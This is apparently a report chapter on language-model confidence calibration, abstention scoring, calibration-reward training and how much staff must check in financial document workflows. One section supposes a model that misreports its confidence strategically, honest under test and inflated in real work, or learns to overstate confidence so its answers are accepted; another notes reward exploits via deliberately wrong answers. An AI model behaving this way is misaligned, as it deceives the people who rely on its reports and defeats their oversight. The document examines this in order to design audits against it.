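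On medical questions, one Qwen model's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). The predictions were far too high on many questions that the model almost always got wrong. They never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model's true accuracy was often lower because it kept choosing the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

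The difference seems to depend on how closely a question resembles the training data. The arithmetic categories resembled one another, while the medical test covered specialties that were absent from the training data. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models questions on science and medicine, the models' predictions followed consistency instead. Across more than 38,000 individual test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely the predicted accuracy followed consistency.

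A model learns from text that contains mistakes, and it can repeat a common mistake as consistently as a fact, with probabilities that may look the same in both cases. On questions similar to its training data, the predictor can learn from marked answers which kinds the model does badly on. On other questions it has no marked answers to learn from, and the best substitute is how consistently the model answers. Consistency is useful when the model is mostly right about what it repeats, but it can't identify the mistakes the model repeats.

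Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each sampled several times. Its answers to 900 are consistent, and 45 of those are wrong. Its answers to the other 100 vary, and 50 of those are wrong. Staff who check the 100 questions with varying answers will find 50 of the 95 errors. Sampling the other 900 again would mostly repeat the same 45 mistakes. Graded cases could show that consistent answers are right 95% of the time, so a confidence of 0.95 in them would be calibrated. But if next year's questions touch on more misconceptions and 180 of the 900 consistent answers are wrong, the answers will be just as consistent and the confidence will still be 0.95, although only 80% will be right.

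An institution can find these errors in two ways, both much better than asking the same model again. It can train a predictor on answers from its own work that have been marked right or wrong, which should catch repeated errors on familiar kinds of question. It can also check answers against outside evidence, even when the model gives them with high confidence ("Auditing the answers that no one reads" covers how many to check).

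These experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. A larger model that works through a problem might catch some of its own mistakes. Yax and colleagues list larger models, reasoning tasks and free-form answers as subjects for further work. The next section covers training that rewards a model for expressing doubt.

### Long answers

A single confidence figure is even less useful for a long report than for a short answer. Suppose a report makes 40 factual claims and each has a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is correct is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A reader who sees "45%" knows that something may be wrong but not where to look. The average, 98%, sounds reassuring even though such a report would contain 0.8 errors on average.

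Separate confidence figures for each claim can show where errors are likely. Suppose 36 of the claims have a confidence of 0.995 and four have 0.845. The average is still 0.98, but the four doubtful claims account for 0.62 of the 0.8 expected errors. If the figures are right, a reader who checks only those four, a tenth of the total, can expect to find more than three-quarters of the errors.

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, built a system to produce such figures. One model writes an answer, and another splits it into claims of at most 15 words that make sense on their own. The system then gives each claim a score from two sources:

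confidence = α × agreement + (1 − α) × verification

Agreement is the share of sampled answers that contain the claim. Verification is a separate judgment of the claim, either stated in words or computed from token probabilities. The researchers chose the weight α, between 0 and 1, using marked answers where they had enough of them. They then corrected the scores with Platt scaling or temperature scaling.

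The next table compares the system with ordinary temperature scaling of whole answers. In each pair, the whole-answer figure comes first.

| Model and questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.096 → 0.006 | 0.165 → 0.208 | 0.77 → 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.044 → 0.126 | 0.205 → 0.198 | 0.56 → 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.045 → 0.200 | 0.287 → 0.357 | 0.51 → 0.55 |
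| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.042 → 0.123 | 0.262 → 0.358 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.118 → 0.412 | 0.027 → 0.330 | 0.41 → 0.37 |

The best result is GPT-4o's ECE of 0.006 on trivia. But its Brier score got worse and its AUROC fell, so its confidence scores became better calibrated and less informative. The other three models had a higher ECE with claim-level scores than with temperature scaling. Llama and Mistral also had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always stating 50% confidence.

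The method failed on TruthfulQA, where a reader would most need it, because GPT-4o gave high confidence to claims built on false premises and the claim-level scores reproduced that confidence. The AUROC of 0.37 means that sorting by confidence would tend to put wrong claims ahead of right ones. This GPT-4o score used verification alone, so agreement might have given a different result. Cross-examination, in which a model questions an answer over several rounds to look for contradictions, lowered the ECE to 0.112, but its AUROC was only 0.41, so it couldn't pick out the false claims either. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that confidence alone is unreliable on such questions and recommend retrieving evidence or probing the answer.

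Claim-level scoring takes about six times as many model calls as a plain answer, and cross-examination takes about ten times as many. Extracting the claims also introduces mistakes, which affected roughly a tenth of the claims in a check of 50 examples. Abbasli and colleagues suggest screening whole answers first and splitting only the suspicious ones into claims. This saves money but skips any answer in which the model is confidently wrong.

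The tests also used answers with about three to six claims each, and models that were no longer new in 2026. In a long report, claims often depend on one another. If an analyst's model misidentifies a company in the opening paragraph, the numbers that follow may all be accurate but describe the wrong company, and checking each claim on its own could miss this. Claim-level figures also don't cover what a report leaves out, so a reviewer who needs a complete account still has to compare the report with the original documents.

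## Scoring and training models to admit when they do not know

An unsure model can also decline to answer. Like a low confidence figure, this shows an institution that a person should handle the case. But most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason why models still hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods.

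Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so it should guess however small the chance. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chat replies out of 10. Under its rubric, "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

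Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores. A method that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions also loses a few lucky correct guesses, so it can lower the score even though the model makes fewer errors.

For some facts, a model can do little except guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues prove under idealized assumptions that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training can teach it to abstain on those questions, but the usual scoring methods discourage this.

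### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to add the scoring rule to each question. The instructions name a confidence target t and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

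This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering beats abstaining only above the target.

| Target t | Points lost for an error | Expected score at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model should give an answer that has an 80% chance of being right if the target is 0.75, but withhold it if the target is 0.9.

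This is Chow's rule applied to an exam. The institution with 10,000 records had a review threshold of 0.975, which corresponds to a penalty of 39 points per error. A test that deducts only one point per error encourages a model to answer at 51% confidence, which is far too low for those records.

Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, including several national exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty. If it is hidden, a model that guesses often will rank above a more cautious one when the penalty is small and below it when the penalty is large, so the ranking depends on a choice that neither model could take into account. They also propose changing the main benchmarks, because few leaderboards include special tests for hallucination.

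Testing a model at a single target checks only whether its confidence is on the right side of that target. At t = 0.75, the model should answer both when it is 76% sure and when it is 99% sure. Asking the same questions at several targets is more informative, since the share of wrong answers should fall as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration", and it doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number.

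### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns show scores calculated from the published percentages under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
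| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats the more cautious model by two points, but it makes nearly three times as many errors. Deducting even a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the order. If each error instead lost a full point, a model that answered nothing would score 0 and beat both, because even the more cautious model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered.

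The standard questions don't mention a penalty, so these scores describe the models' default behavior. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, repeated the comparison with and without telling the models how they would be scored. By default, GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right. When the prompt stated that only right answers would earn credit, it gave no answer to 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

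The extra answers also indicate how well GPT-5-mini had chosen when to abstain. It answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave by default. It had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, though its threshold for answering was still too low for anyone who needs to avoid errors.

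Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on four leading models of early 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they differed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so the remedy would look harmful on an ordinary leaderboard. When each error lost a point, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 28 out of 100. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained on the penalized score.

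Stating the penalty helped even without the remedy, raising GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 when the penalty was 1. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, where each would have done better by never answering. An institution therefore can't assume that a model told to answer "only if 90% sure" will be right 90% of the time when it answers.

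### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

One benchmark that does deduct points for errors is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its questions are difficult and factual, and cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. The penalty is therefore 1, which implies a confidence target of 0.5. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0.

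The company has since included the test in its headline index, the kind of change Kalai and colleagues wanted. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how this affected the index's early results. Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the questions right, but its "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was 88%, so it rarely abstained when it should have.

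Scores have risen a great deal since then. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version, introduced in October, omits questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. The next table compares Carbon and Fable 5.1. Carbon's figures for right and wrong answers are derived from its net score and its 11% hallucination rate.

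| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 2 |

Fable had the highest accuracy of any model on the test and would lead Carbon by about nine points if errors were not penalized. But about one in four of the answers it gave was wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's. A researcher who checks every answer anyway might prefer Fable, while an office that wants to accept answers unchecked would be better off with Carbon. Either model might behave differently if told about a larger penalty.

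A penalty of 1 point per wrong answer can also leave extra guessing unpunished. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 got 65.4% of the original questions right and its successor, Fable 5.1, got 67.2%. The hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model didn't get right where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers therefore each rose by about 1.8 points, and the net score didn't change. With a penalty of 3, it would have dropped by about 3.6 points.

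Artificial Analysis also runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, and treats errors more strictly in it. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. But the score can't go below zero, so a model that can't do the task scores no worse by trying than by declining.

### Rewarding accurate confidence during training

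Developers can build such incentives into training as well. Reasoning models usually learn by attempting many problems while a program checks the answers and gives a reward of 1 for each right one. This reward ignores confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q with every answer and changed the reward to

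reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At a confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

It may look as if a model could exploit this reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Such an answer is perfectly calibrated, but it earns exactly 0. An answer with a chance p of being right earns, on average,

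p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals the chance that its answer is right, p. The expected score is then p², so an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, and even one with a 10% chance scores 0.01. The model therefore scores highest by giving the answer it considers most likely and reporting the true chance that it is right.

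This depends on the first term, the reward for correctness. With the Brier score alone, a model that gave an answer with an honest 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average, while one that gave a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could teach large models to make such errors.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it wouldn't work as the second term. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 on average for correctness and lose 0.69 on the logarithmic score, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. The deliberate error would score higher whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1, the reward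 for a right answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

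| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

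On the other sets, the calibration reward more than halved the ECE compared with ordinary training. But a typical gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy is still far too large for an institution that needs to tell 95% from 99%. Damani and colleagues say that calibration error outside the training domain is often high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several different answers to the same question, only one of which could be right.

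The new reward improved calibration more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty did. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis, and skipping it shortened the model's responses by more than half.

### Training a model to rank its answers

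Calibration alone doesn't tell staff which answers to check, as the flat figures in the opening section showed. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Selective prediction aims for a low error rate among answers whose confidence is above the review threshold, wherever the user sets it.

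The method sorts a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives more weight to the more confident ones. It adds an answer's weight to the score if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. In a batch of four, the weights from least to most confident would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so an error in the most confident answer lowers the score about eight times as much as an error in the least confident one. The actual batches had 1,536 answers.

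This reward depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so it doesn't train the model to make the figures accurate. In tests on HotpotQA, the most confident 10% of answers from the model trained this way were right 66.0% of the time, against 53.5% with the calibration reward. But its calibration error (ECE) was higher, at 0.24 against 0.05. An institution with enough marked cases could probably get both a better order and accurate figures by training with this reward first, then correcting the figures with a method such as Platt scaling, which keeps the order the same.

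Luo and colleagues also simulated a use with higher stakes. They tested models trained on HotpotQA on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models got between 57% and 59% of these right overall. The researchers wanted 75% accuracy among the answers they kept, so they chose a confidence threshold for each model using 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 new ones.

The model trained for ranking kept 3.0% of the new questions and got 30 of those 38 right (78.9%). The one trained with the calibration reward kept 1.4% and got 13 of 18 right (72.2%), so it missed the target. One more right answer would have put the second model above the target as well, so the test is weak evidence that one method controls errors better than the other.

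The result is stronger evidence about how much people must still check, because they would have had to handle 97% of the questions just to reach an accuracy that no hospital would accept. The threshold for the ranking model was a stated confidence of 100%, but the model was right on only about 79% of the questions that met it. Luo and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could keep more answers at the same error rate.

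### Too many abstentions

A low hallucination rate is not evidence that a model knows much, because a model can avoid all errors by declining every question. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44.

The net score deals with this better, since a model that always abstains gets 0 and the best models now score far above that. With a large penalty, however, a capable model can score below 0, which isn't necessarily a flaw in the scoring. If an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model that is right 80% of the time does more harm than good when nobody checks it. A buyer should still ask separately for the share of questions answered and the error rate among them, because the net score alone doesn't show when a model answers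 very few questions.

Abstaining also discards information, as the yes-or-no rain forecasts did. A clerk who has to complete a record anyway may find a 70% guess a useful starting point. Kalai and colleagues reply that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers, particularly from people who ignore warnings about low confidence. An answer with its confidence level is probably more useful to trained staff who have a checking procedure, but an abstention may be safer for the public.

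### Questions without an answer key

Both training methods need a program that can mark each answer right or wrong, as it can with the answer to an equation. Luo and colleagues say that this requirement excludes open-ended writing and long conversations, which make up much of what offices use language models for. A program can't check whether a contract clause is prudent, for example.

Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to new subjects. The calibration reward lowered the ECE on six unfamiliar sets, and training for ranking also improved selection on short programming tasks, which neither training set included. But all these tasks had answers that could be marked automatically, so they don't show how well confidence would work for advice or analysis. An institution could have experts mark a sample of such work, but that uses some of the time that confidence figures are supposed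 to save. If the experts often disagree, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' experts did over injury codes, the model will learn to predict their habits along with the right answers.

### Confidence in tests and in real work

A stated penalty also signals to the model that it is being tested. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining after a single instruction about scoring. It was following the instruction rather than deceiving anyone, but the result shows how much its rate of answering depends on the stakes stated in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence target in ordinary use. An institution can at least include such an instruction in its own prompts and test the model with those exact prompts.

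A model that misreported its confidence strategically, for example to get its work accepted, would be a harder problem. It could give honest figures whenever a question looked like a test and inflated ones in real work. Its test results would be identical to an honest model's, and a larger test would reduce sampling error but still wouldn't separate the two. The test measures how often answers given with 0.99 confidence are right under test conditions, while the institution needs to know how often they are right in its own files. Kalai, Damani and Luo and their colleagues didn't look for this behavior in their experiments, so good scores there can't rule it out.

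Keeping test questions private solves only part of the problem. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points, so models probably didn't do well by memorizing the published questions. But a model could presumably recognize the private questions as a test just as easily as the published ones.

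A model can learn to misreport its confidence without planning to. Under the calibration reward, stating q when the true chance is p lowers the average reward by (q − p)² compared with stating p. Suppose the true chance is 0.90 and the institution accepts answers at 0.975. Reporting 0.975 lowers the average reward by 0.075², or about 0.006 points, when a right answer is worth 1. If another part of the training rewards accepted answers by even slightly more than that, the model gets a higher total reward by overstating its confidence. A proper scoring rule guarantees honest reports only when nothing else depends on the report, and in an office people use the confidence figure to decide whether to check the work.

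The best protection is to check a random sample of real outputs, including some with high confidence, and to choose the sample after the model has produced them, so that it cannot tell which ones someone will check. "Auditing the answers that no one reads" explains how to do this. Even then, calibration limits only the number of errors at each confidence level. Among the 6,000 records marked 0.99, a calibrated model may make 60 errors. If all 60 were payments to the same supplier, the model would still be calibrated, and an audit that only counted errors would find the expected 1%. The auditors would also have to look at which records were wrong.

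## How much a regulated financial firm must still check

A bank that uses a language model to read its paperwork needs to know what share of the output its staff must still check. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) set out to measure that share, the verification burden, across six document workflows of the kind that regulated financial firms run every day.

| Workflow | Task | Documents | Accuracy |
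|---|---|---|---|
| Field extraction | copy twelve fields from a fund's terms | synthetic | 100% |
| Entity screening | compare the parties in a subscription document with a list of 36 names | synthetic | 98% |
| Reconciliation | decide whether a closing balance fits 15 to 24 transactions, and give any discrepancy | synthetic | 80% |
| Classification | put a client in the right category under European investment rules, and give the criterion | synthetic | 89% |
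| Summary | summarize a filing in under 400 words, with sources | real | 96% |
| Comparison | compare fees and liquidity terms in four filings | real | 88% |

For the last two workflows, a script checked only whether the cited passages or numbers appeared in the filing, so a misleading summary could still score well.

Ahuja ran each workflow on four models (a leading commercial one, a mid-range commercial one and two with downloadable weights) and in three versions. The plain version just does the task. The second also cites a passage and states a confidence for each element (a single answer, such as one field or one amount), and declines when the document doesn't support an answer. The third adds a self-check, in which the model rereads its output against the source and corrects it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations three times, which produced 5,093 scored elements.

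A combination passed the "demonstration bar" if it got every element right in one run on one case, which is about what a committee sees when a vendor shows off a product. The "production bar" has four criteria:

- accuracy of at least 99% over all cases and repeats
- the same output every time from the same input
- at least 95% of cited passages actually present in the source
- an AUROC of at least 0.70 for stated confidence

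Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the first bar and 32 passed the second. Of the 25 that passed only the first, 22 failed the second at least partly because of accuracy, and three failed only because their output changed between runs. One open model got 93% of all elements right but only 32% of those in reconciliation. It was about as accurate as a coin toss at detecting whether the balance was off, and much less accurate at giving the amount. Someone who saw it detect one discrepancy might have thought it was reliable.

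A plain tool can pass the production bar and still count as needing a check on every element of its output. The plain version gives no confidence estimates, so it has no AUROC to test, and Ahuja evidently didn't fail it for that.

### Calculating the burden

Ahuja allowed a residual error of 1% of elements. For each combination, a script used half the cases to choose the confidence threshold that would keep errors within this limit, then applied it to the other half. A firm would have to set its threshold the same way, since it can mark the answers in a pilot but doesn't know which of next month's answers will be wrong.

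Suppose the first half has 200 elements and four are wrong, with confidences of 0.97, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. At most two errors are allowed to remain, so staff can accept everything above 0.80. If 90 of the 200 elements in the second half are at 0.80 or below, staff must check those 90, a burden of 45%. If three of the accepted elements turn out to be wrong, the residual error is 1.5% and the threshold has failed.

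Ahuja also calculated a burden with hindsight, by choosing the threshold after seeing all the errors.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Burden with hindsight | Burden on unseen cases | Error limit held | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | none | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| With citations and confidence | 94.8% | 0.63 | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| With self-check as well | 94.8% | 0.65 | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

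Ahuja concludes that asking for citations and confidence cuts the checking burden from 100% to 49%. Adding the self-check cuts it to 44% but takes 2.3 times as long as the plain version. The extra 12 seconds or so of computing would be worthwhile if the self-check really saved staff about a tenth of their remaining checks.

### Where the saving comes from

The figure for the plain version is 100% because the rule sends every element to staff when there are no confidence figures to sort them by, however well the models perform. This includes field extraction, where the plain version made no mistakes. A real firm that had checked a few hundred extracted fields and found no errors would probably no longer check them all.

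The hindsight column gives a fairer comparison. With no confidence to sort by, a firm can check either everything or nothing, so the plain version's 37.5% is what would result if 15 of its 24 combinations had stayed within the 1% limit without checking and the other nine had needed full checking. The plain version has the lowest burden of the three here because it was slightly more accurate. A firm that tested each workflow and accepted the reliable ones without further checks might therefore avoid about as much checking as one that relied on stated confidence, though it would still have to confirm that on new cases.

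The AUROC figures also suggest that confidence scores did little to reduce checking. Both averages are below Ahuja's threshold of 0.70. In the second version, 52 of every 1,000 elements are wrong, so staff have to find 42 of them to reduce the error rate to 1%. If they picked elements at random, they would have to check 81%. If they used confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.63, and the scores for right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve, they would still have to check about 66%. The actual burden was lower, probably because the errors were concentrated in a few workflows, leaving others with almost none.

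The hindsight burden should be a lower bound, yet for the self-checking version it is higher than the burden on unseen cases (47.0% against 43.5%). That can't happen if both figures cover the same cases and meet the error limit. The limit didn't hold in four combinations, so staff would have checked too little there. The two columns may also cover different work. Ahuja tested the limit on 20 combinations per version, although six workflows and four models make 24, and doesn't explain the difference. The comparison workflow uses only four filings, apparently as a single case, which can't be split in half. If the last column of burdens leaves out this difficult workflow, both the 44% and the 49% are too favorable.

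Ahuja writes that only the self-checking version breaks the error limit, but the table shows three failures without the self-check and four with it. A difference of one combination in 20 isn't evidence that either version is safer.

Even 17 out of 20 is weak evidence, because the test sets were tiny. The accuracies reported for reconciliation suggest that it had four cases with two answers each. Half of those eight answers, run three times, make 12 elements. One accepted error among 12 is 8%, so "within 1%" could only mean no accepted errors. Each case also went through 36 runs (four models, three versions, three repeats), so the 5,093 elements come from only about 140 distinct questions. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a formula showing that a firm needs about 299 independent elements without an error to be 95% confident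 that the error rate is below 1% (see "Auditing the answers that no one reads").

The second version also added citations, confidence and permission to decline all at once. The burden calculation uses only the confidence, but having to find a passage may have changed how confident the model was, and being allowed to decline may have changed which answers it gave. A version with confidence but no citations would have separated these effects. Citations could also make each check faster, which a count of elements doesn't measure.

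Ahuja also acknowledges that this is one researcher's small study, that its acceptance bars are based on a practitioner's judgment, and that most of its documents are cleaner than real ones. One answer key for the classification task was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. None of Ahuja's automatic checks caught this. A firm that sets its threshold using answers its own staff have marked runs the same risk.

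### A larger test from a bank

Researchers at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, ran a similar test on far more fields in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They had two models read images of invoices and advertising order forms from public collections and state a confidence for each field. They wanted errors in at most 10% of the fields accepted without a check. The stated confidence let them accept between 0.1% and 7% of fields, so staff would have had to check nearly all of them.

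They then built a separate confidence score, which combines the model's stated confidence with evidence about whether the print is legible, whether ordinary text-recognition software reads the same text, whether the value sits where that field usually sits on similar forms, and whether a second model gives the same answer. This score had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on every collection, compared with 0.55 to 0.74 for stated confidence. Using it, they could accept between 49% and 72% of fields within the same limit.

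I think accuracy explains most of the difference from Ahuja's 49% burden, as it would for any such pair of tests, and the numbers support this.

 

The models in the bank's test read only 52% to 64% of fields correctly. Ahuja's models were right about 95% of the time, so they would have met a 10% error limit with no checking.

A 10% limit is also very loose for payments, since Jin and colleagues describe a single wrongly approved amount as a critical error. With a 5% limit, the bank's score accepted only 28% of fields on real invoices, even when it could draw on both models, compared with 68% on synthetic ones. This is a reason to expect that a firm would have to check more of its own paperwork than Ahuja reports.

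A confidence figure that is too high can be worse than none. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model review short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, after planting a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When told the true error rate, the model caught every planted error. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. Lijo set each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours of later work, so the model saved 21 minutes per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work. The model was following the times given in its prompt, so human reviewers might behave differently.

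### From fields to forms

Firms usually release whole documents, not single fields. If a form has twelve fields and each has a 0.99 chance of being right, the chance that the whole form is right is 0.99¹², or 89%, provided the errors are independent. So a firm that meets Ahuja's 1% limit on fields could still send out one form in nine with a mistake. To get 99% of forms fully right, it would need an error rate of about one field in 1,200.

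Errors on the same form often aren't independent. A blurred scan can spoil several fields, and a model that mistakes one column for another may get every amount wrong. Each row of the next table shows 1,000 forms with 120 wrong fields among 12,000, or 1%.

| How the errors fall | Forms with an error | Forms fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same form | 120 | 88% |
| Independently | 114 | 89% |
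| All twelve fields of a form wrong together | 10 | 99% |

When errors cluster, fewer forms are wrong, but each wrong form has many more errors. Clustering also makes checking easier, because finding one wrong field is a reason to read the rest of the form. Multiplying the twelve confidence figures gives 0.89 in every row, which would be far too low for the last row. Lonkar therefore recommends testing confidence on the unit the firm acts on, so a firm that releases whole forms should record how often whole forms are right.

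Errors that cluster across forms are more dangerous. If a model misreads one supplier's template, it can get all of that supplier's invoices wrong, and a pilot that didn't include the supplier wouldn't reveal the problem. A hundred invoices on one template are also much weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than a hundred on different templates.

If staff can skip 51% of fields and the doubtful ones are scattered independently, only about three forms in 10,000 have no doubtful field. Staff would have to open almost every form and check about half the fields on each. If opening the document and finding the right place takes most of the time, skipping 51% of fields saves much less than half the work.

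A count of wrong fields also gives every error the same weight. In one of Lonkar's examples, a bank statement shows a payroll payment of 480,000 in parentheses, meaning that the money went out. A system that drops the parentheses copies every digit correctly but records the payment as a receipt. Lonkar proposes separate error limits for amounts, signs and account identifiers, so that thousands of correct descriptions can't offset a few errors like this.

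### How long checking takes

Ahuja's study measures the burden as a share of elements, not of working hours, because nobody in it reviewed any output. The British government has timed its own staff on a different task, checking how its AI tool, Consult, sorted the public's replies to policy proposals by theme. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed the themes the tool had assigned to 87,738 replies about disability benefits. The median check took 19 seconds, and 78% of checks took less than a minute.

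In the main phase, reviewers checked 70,738 replies, one reviewer to each, which would take more than 370 hours even if the average check were as short as the median. They left the themes unchanged in 73% of cases, and a good confidence figure could have spared them many of those checks. It might not have helped with the most common correction, adding a theme the tool had missed, because a missing theme would have no confidence figure. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed.

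According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult also sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is 1.6 seconds per reply, so they can't have read them all unless many experts each spent 22 hours. At 19 seconds per reply, they would have checked about 4,200 in 22 hours. The checking time seems to be low more because they checked few of the replies than because they worked quickly.

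Practice doesn't necessarily make checking faster. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* that Swedish clinicians took a median of 93 seconds to edit an AI-drafted medical note, and that this time did not fall significantly as they kept using the tool. The researchers measured from the first edit to the last, so they missed any reading before the first edit. They also left out 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, and some of them work for the company that sells the tool.

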